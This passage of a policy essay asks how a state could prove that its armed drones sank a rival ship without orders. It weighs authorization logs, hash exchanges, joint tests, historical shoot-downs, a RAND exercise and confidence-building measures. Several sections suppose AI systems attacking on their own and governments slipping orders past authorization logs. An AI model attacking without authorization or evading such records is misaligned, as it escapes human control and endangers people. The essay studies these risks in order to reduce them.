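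A's denial has the same weakness, even if A is honest. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". According to Fearon, such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate.

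Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is more optimistic about diplomacy. A threatened state can fight or back down, but it can also build weapons, look for allies or strike first. In Trager's model, which includes these reactions, statements that involve no sacrifice in themselves can still change what a rival believes about a state's intentions.

A's denial may also have consequences of this kind. By saying that its drones attacked without orders, A admits to its neighbours, its allies and potential buyers of the drones that it cannot control them. This admission is embarrassing, so B can give it some weight. But a guilty A would probably accept the embarrassment if the alternative were a counter-strike.

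### Making the record costly to fake

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make its statements more believable by attaching a cost to them. It can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands, by arranging for its own public to punish it if it breaks its word. A would sink costs by fitting authorization gates to its drones, and would tie its hands by announcing at home that the gates have no secret override.

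Expense alone isn't enough, because the signal has to be one that a dishonest state would be less willing to send. Suppose that joining a record scheme is worth 5 points to A, because B would be more likely to believe it after an accident. The equipment, the delays and the lost secrecy cost 2 points, so an honest A gains 3. A government that wants to keep the option of secret attacks would also lose that option, which it values at 6 points. It would end up 3 points worse off, so it stays out. Joining is therefore informative if:

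cost of joining < benefit of joining < cost of joining + value of the secret attacks given up

If A's officers can easily send orders without logging them, a dishonest government gives up almost nothing by joining, so it joins too. Making the scheme more burdensome wouldn't solve this, because at a loss of 6 points the honest government would also stay out.

If A and B agree on the design in advance, A cannot wait until after the sinking to choose which records count. B's engineers can also look for inputs that the log does not cover. And if B has approved the design, it will find it harder to dismiss the results later.

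If both navies exchange hashes in peacetime, each commits to the contents of its log before any incident, and neither has to admit that it is the one under suspicion. If a neutral party, like Altmann's trusted intermediary, also holds the hashes, B could not claim that it never received one that supports A. Even with both measures, a commander could still leave an order out of the log.

Joint tests are more useful against orders left out of the log. B's engineers could spend a week trying to make one of A's drones fire without a logged order. If they failed, B would have some reason to think that A's officers would fail too, though the officers would have more time and know the drone better. Altmann suggests that states test glass boxes together, as some have done with methods for verifying nuclear disarmament. In one project, British and Norwegian officials rehearsed an inspection of a mock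 warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state. Unlike A and B, though, Britain and Norway are allies.

Rivals have agreed on technical checks before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, a measurement that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet do the same for harmful behaviour by an AI system. A joint test could therefore show B that the gate blocks unlogged orders. But A also needs B to believe that the drones' AI would not attack a ship by itself, and there is no accepted test for that.

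Some governments would object to the tests themselves. According to Shugart's CNAS report, China tends to think that verification favours the stronger side. China also sees trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. If B had the weaker navy, it might see A's offer of joint tests as an attempt to study its ships.

### Months to check, hours to decide

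Altmann's scheme allows months to pass before anyone examines the recordings. A court could wait that long, but B's leaders might have to decide within hours whether the sinking was the start of a war. Shugart's CNAS report warns that in a missile battle at sea, a smaller navy that fires a surprise first salvo may become the larger one in minutes. If B waits for an inspector and A attacks again, B could lose much of its fleet.

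A would therefore have to release its evidence in stages, beginning with whatever B can check at once.

| Time since the sinking | What A could provide | What B could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | The latest checkpoint, and a recall of the other drones | A can no longer rewrite the log unnoticed, and the drones are leaving |
| One day | Every logged order to drone 2 | Whether the log contains an order that covers the attack |
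| Several weeks | The surviving drones and the AI model | Whether the AI might have attacked by itself |
| Up to a year | Orders that A had kept back to protect other operations | Whether the redactions hid anything important |

The recall may matter most in the first few hours, because B can watch it on radar without relying on A's word. It makes a second attack less likely and gives B time to look at the log. It doesn't prove A is innocent, since a government that wanted only one ship sunk would also recall its drones.

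Evidence sent to B's capital also has to reach the people who might shoot. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys describes the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It had been out of contact with its commanders for two days when American warships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. Some of the crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that they were not and refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo. If one of B's captains were cut off in the same way, with A's drones still nearby, even a perfect log in the capital would not help the captain decide whether to fire.

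The timing may also affect what B can lawfully do. Leys follows a traditional standard for using force before an attack, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. Once B has seen the drones turn for home, it will be harder for B to claim such a need, even if it still suspects that A ordered the first attack. If the drones stay close to B's ships, the danger could be immediate even if A is innocent.

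### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Crew members told the captain, who had less than five minutes to decide, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

The ship's computers had recorded their radar data on magnetic tape. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* compares the tapes to a black box and says they let investigators verify the timing of events. The Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* reported that, according to the ship's records, the airliner was climbing and flying much more slowly than the 450 knots first estimated. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air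 Flight 655* (1988) found the ship's sensor data accurate but could not explain why the crew had thought the aircraft was descending.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's computer had changed the airliner's tracking number and given the old one to an American navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew correctly replied that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the jet.

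The tapes therefore contradicted the United States' first account and shifted suspicion from the ship's computers to its crew. The Pentagon released an unclassified version of the report 47 days after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the report rejected Iran's charge that the Americans had deliberately shot down the aircraft, but Iran did not drop the charge.

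The dispute was over what the crew had believed, not whether the captain had ordered the missile launch, and a radar tape is only indirect evidence of belief. Iran also had little reason to trust the US Navy's investigation of its own ship. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made matters worse by writing, in an endorsement published with the report, that Iran should bear the principal responsibility. A would do better to release its log without also arguing about whose fault the sinking was.

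### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow called the flight a spy mission. Soviet searchers recovered the flight recorders that year, but the government kept them secret. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* reports that a memo led officials working for Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, to the recorders in 1992.

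Even then, Russia handed over the evidence in pieces. Yeltsin released a set of documents in October 1992, and The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S* quotes an expression of regret that "our country did not tell the truth". Japan and South Korea called the disclosure "unsatisfactory", according to The Moscow Times' *Questions About KAL 007*. In November, Yeltsin gave South Korea the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape, although the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin to Seoul* (1992) described them as the flight data and voice recorders. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, says it did not receive the original tapes until 8 January 1993.

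Technicians then read the tapes in France, as the agency had arranged in 1983, when nobody outside the Soviet Union knew that the tapes had survived. ICAO (1993) reported that Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States had observer status in the investigation. The data showed that the airliner had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off. The agency found no evidence that the crew knew they were off course, which weakened the claim that the airliner was on a spy flight.

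The government that hid the recorders had evidence against its own story, and they became public only after that government no longer existed. A might also hide a recorder that it recovered from the strait before B could reach it, so someone other than A should hold A's checkpoints before any incident. The arrangement with France is more encouraging. Governments agreed on where to read the tapes while they were still bitterly divided over the attack, and the arrangement still worked nearly ten years later.

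### The missile that landed in Pakistan

India's accidental missile launch of March 2022 is closer to A's problem, because India maintained that nobody had decided to attack. On 9 March, an unarmed Indian missile crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, killing no one. Two days later, India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and announced an internal inquiry.

Pakistan had tracked the missile on radar, so it had its own record of the flight, but not of what had happened at the launch site. It rejected India's internal inquiry as insufficient and demanded a joint one, which India did not grant. In March, India had blamed a technical malfunction. In August, it dismissed three air force officers and attributed the launch mainly to their failure to follow standard procedures. Pakistan called the outcome unsatisfactory and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

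A joint inquiry could have examined the launch records and questioned the officers. Without one, Pakistan could not check either explanation. It never accepted India's account, but it did not retaliate. India had fired a single unarmed missile, which killed nobody, and had admitted the launch within two days. B might also hold back without believing A, but the deaths of its sailors would make that much harder.

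### RAND's exercise with rogue AI agents

Some evidence suggests that officials would respond differently if they thought an AI system had acted by itself. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on the RAND exercise mentioned at the beginning, which they ran four times from spring 2025 with different people each time. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

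Each session took two hours. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first half, a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world, with no known motive.

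While the attacker was still unknown, the participants' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

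The participants saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also listed steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. They favoured more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks would follow, which is another reason for A to recall its drones at once.

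The exercise is good evidence that officials would want to know whether anybody had ordered an attack, but weaker evidence that A's log would satisfy them. In the second half, the organisers told the participants that AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a foreign government's denial. The agents also had no known government behind them, whereas B already knows that the drones belong to A. Smith and colleagues were looking for gaps in American preparations, not measuring how much a particular piece of evidence would change a decision.

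### How far B's belief would have to move

B might find A's account more believable and still retaliate. Suppose that B assigns a harm L to retaliating when nobody ordered the attack, and a harm M to holding back when somebody did. L might be a needless war, and M a second attack that retaliation would have prevented. B does less expected harm by retaliating if its estimate of the chance that somebody ordered the attack is higher than:

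L / (L + M)

If L is 4 and M is 6, the threshold is 40%. In the earlier calculation, an ordered attack had a 40% chance of leaving a clean log, and such a log lowered B's estimate from 50% to about 30%, so B would not retaliate. But if B started at 80%, the same log would lower the estimate only to 63%, and B would still retaliate.

The threshold also depends on what B fears. If B thought a needless war much worse, with L at 14, the threshold would be 70%, and even the suspicious B would hold back after seeing the log. These numbers are invented, but they show that A's log is most likely to matter when B is undecided. B also has options between a counter-strike and doing nothing, such as expelling diplomats or seizing one of A's ships, so a log too weak to prevent a response might still make it milder.

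### Three views of how B should respond

Suppose now that B's whole cabinet accepts that nobody ordered the sinking. Its members could still disagree about what to do.

The foreign minister wants to hold back. Retaliation is supposed to deter A's leaders from deciding to attack again, but they never decided to attack. A counter-strike would kill sailors who had nothing to do with the sinking. A's leaders, knowing that they gave no order, would regard it as unprovoked, and each government would then think that the other had started the war. And if B punishes an accident as severely as a deliberate attack, A has little reason to keep records, admit a malfunction or open its log.

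The justice minister thinks A should answer for its drones regardless of intent. A armed them and sent them into a busy strait, and B's sailors had no say in the risk. Gubrud and Altmann propose a similar rule for individuals, under which neither the commander nor the operator could escape responsibility by citing a weapon's technical limitations.

Excusing A could also make it careless. Suppose better software would cost A $20 million a year and lower the annual chance of an unordered sinking from 5% to 1%. If A has to pay $1 billion in compensation for each sinking, the software saves it an average of $40 million a year, so A buys it. If a clean log reduced the compensation by three quarters, the software would save only $10 million a year, and A would be better off without it. A might even stop testing its drones thoroughly, because a test that revealed a fault would leave evidence that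 A had known about the risk.

The intelligence chief worries that B's acceptance would show other governments how to attack without being blamed. Lawfare makes the general point that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. An authorization record is meant to supply such evidence, but a government that found a way around it could attack and then offer the record as proof of its innocence. Suppose that, of ten sinkings with a clean log, nine were accidents and one was deliberate. If B's leniency tempted governments into eight more secret attacks, a clean log would accompany nine accidents and nine deliberate attacks. Even with the same cryptography, the chance that a clean log concealed an order would rise from 10% to 50%.

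The foreign minister and the justice minister disagree less than they seem to, since one is talking mainly about force and the other about liability. B could demand full compensation and the grounding of the drones whatever the log shows, and use the log only to decide whether to strike back. A clean log would then not reduce what A owes for carelessness. The remaining dispute is whether paying compensation and losing the use of the drones would be enough to make a navy careful. A billion dollars may be a small price for controlling an important strait, and experience with autonomous weapons is too limited to settle the question.

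The intelligence chief and the foreign minister disagree about how far ahead to look. Holding back may be the best response to this sinking but a bad rule if other governments are watching and can easily get around their own logs. Leniency should tempt fewer of them to try this if joint tests have shown that the gates are hard to bypass. If the gates are easy to bypass, the cabinet was wrong to trust the log so much.

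B can also limit what a guilty government would gain. It could insist that A ground every drone of the same type until inspectors find the fault, so that A could not soon use the same weapon and excuse again. It could also warn that it will treat a second "malfunction" of the same kind as an attack that A knowingly tolerated. These conditions would also burden an innocent A, but an innocent A should want to ground drones that attack ships without orders.

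### Confidence-building measures

Rival governments often agree on modest steps, called confidence-building measures, to make accidents less likely and easier to explain. These usually demand less of a state than a treaty that limits weapons. The rules for drone behaviour that CNAS suggested in 2021 were part of Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement". The agreement could also include advance notice of deployments in disputed areas, talks between the two armed forces and a hotline for use during an incident. A could use the hotline to send B its latest checkpoint and announce the recall of its drones.

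Horowitz and Scharre also consider a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems would fire only if someone fired at them first. If two navies followed it, neither side's drones would start a fight.

States might not keep to such a rule in a war. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare set rules for how ships could attack and seize merchant vessels. Submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so navies abandoned the rules. Drones that had to wait for the enemy to shoot first could be at a similar disadvantage.

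The CNAS report also proposes marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals that show how independently they are operating. This could help B judge whether an officer was likely to have chosen the target. But B would have to trust A to signal honestly, because A could switch on the "autonomous" light just before a remotely controlled attack and blame the AI afterwards.

Past agreements have had mixed results. According to Shugart's CNAS report, the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less serious, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. The limits may have prevented more deaths, but soldiers still died. Shugart concludes that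 such measures can help states that want to avoid a conflict but cannot restrain a state that wants one.

Hotlines also fail if nobody answers them. Shugart's report describes China as treating military contacts with the United States as a reward for good behaviour, so those contacts may be unavailable when relations are at their worst. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI agents that both sides already knew before a crisis. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, psychology and organisational behaviour are likely to shape how people use AI more than the technology itself does, so confidence-building measures could have a role.

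A and B could add an exchange of checkpoints to an agreement of this kind. Shugart's proposals would let either side suspend most measures at any time, which makes them easier to sign. A right to suspend would do limited damage to order logs, because B would notice at once if A's checkpoints stopped arriving. If A had suspended the exchange a week before the sinking, B would have good reason to doubt A's denial.

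Few people have worked on these ideas. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study the proposed incidents agreement and related measures. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in a workshop partly funded by the grant thought people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the years before.

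### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China have had an agreement on maritime consultation since 1998 and a memorandum on encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014. Shugart's report found that such agreements would need changes to cover uncrewed ships. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement would not cover drones with non-nuclear missiles, such as A's. Fujimoto and Benz, writing in 2026, think it may still be too early for a treaty limiting military AI, because governments are still working out how they want to use it. They see confidence-building measures as a more realistic step for now.

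The political climate has also become less favourable to inspections and limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mainly within a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. By 2024, according to Altmann, more than 100 states wanted a binding agreement and ten opposed one, but the consensus rule had prevented negotiations. Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* cites a campaign group's analysis of 58 submissions to the UN secretary-general that year, 47 of which supported some kind of ban or regulation. China, India, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States were among the countries that remained opposed or undecided. Several of these countries make advanced military drones,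 so they are among the states most likely to end up in A's position.

Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Code and Conflict* describes informal consultations there as a chance to consider which further rules are needed. By early December 2026, we had found no report of whether the convention's members had agreed to negotiate a treaty. We had also found no public agreement between the United States and China on what to do when an armed drone attacks without orders.
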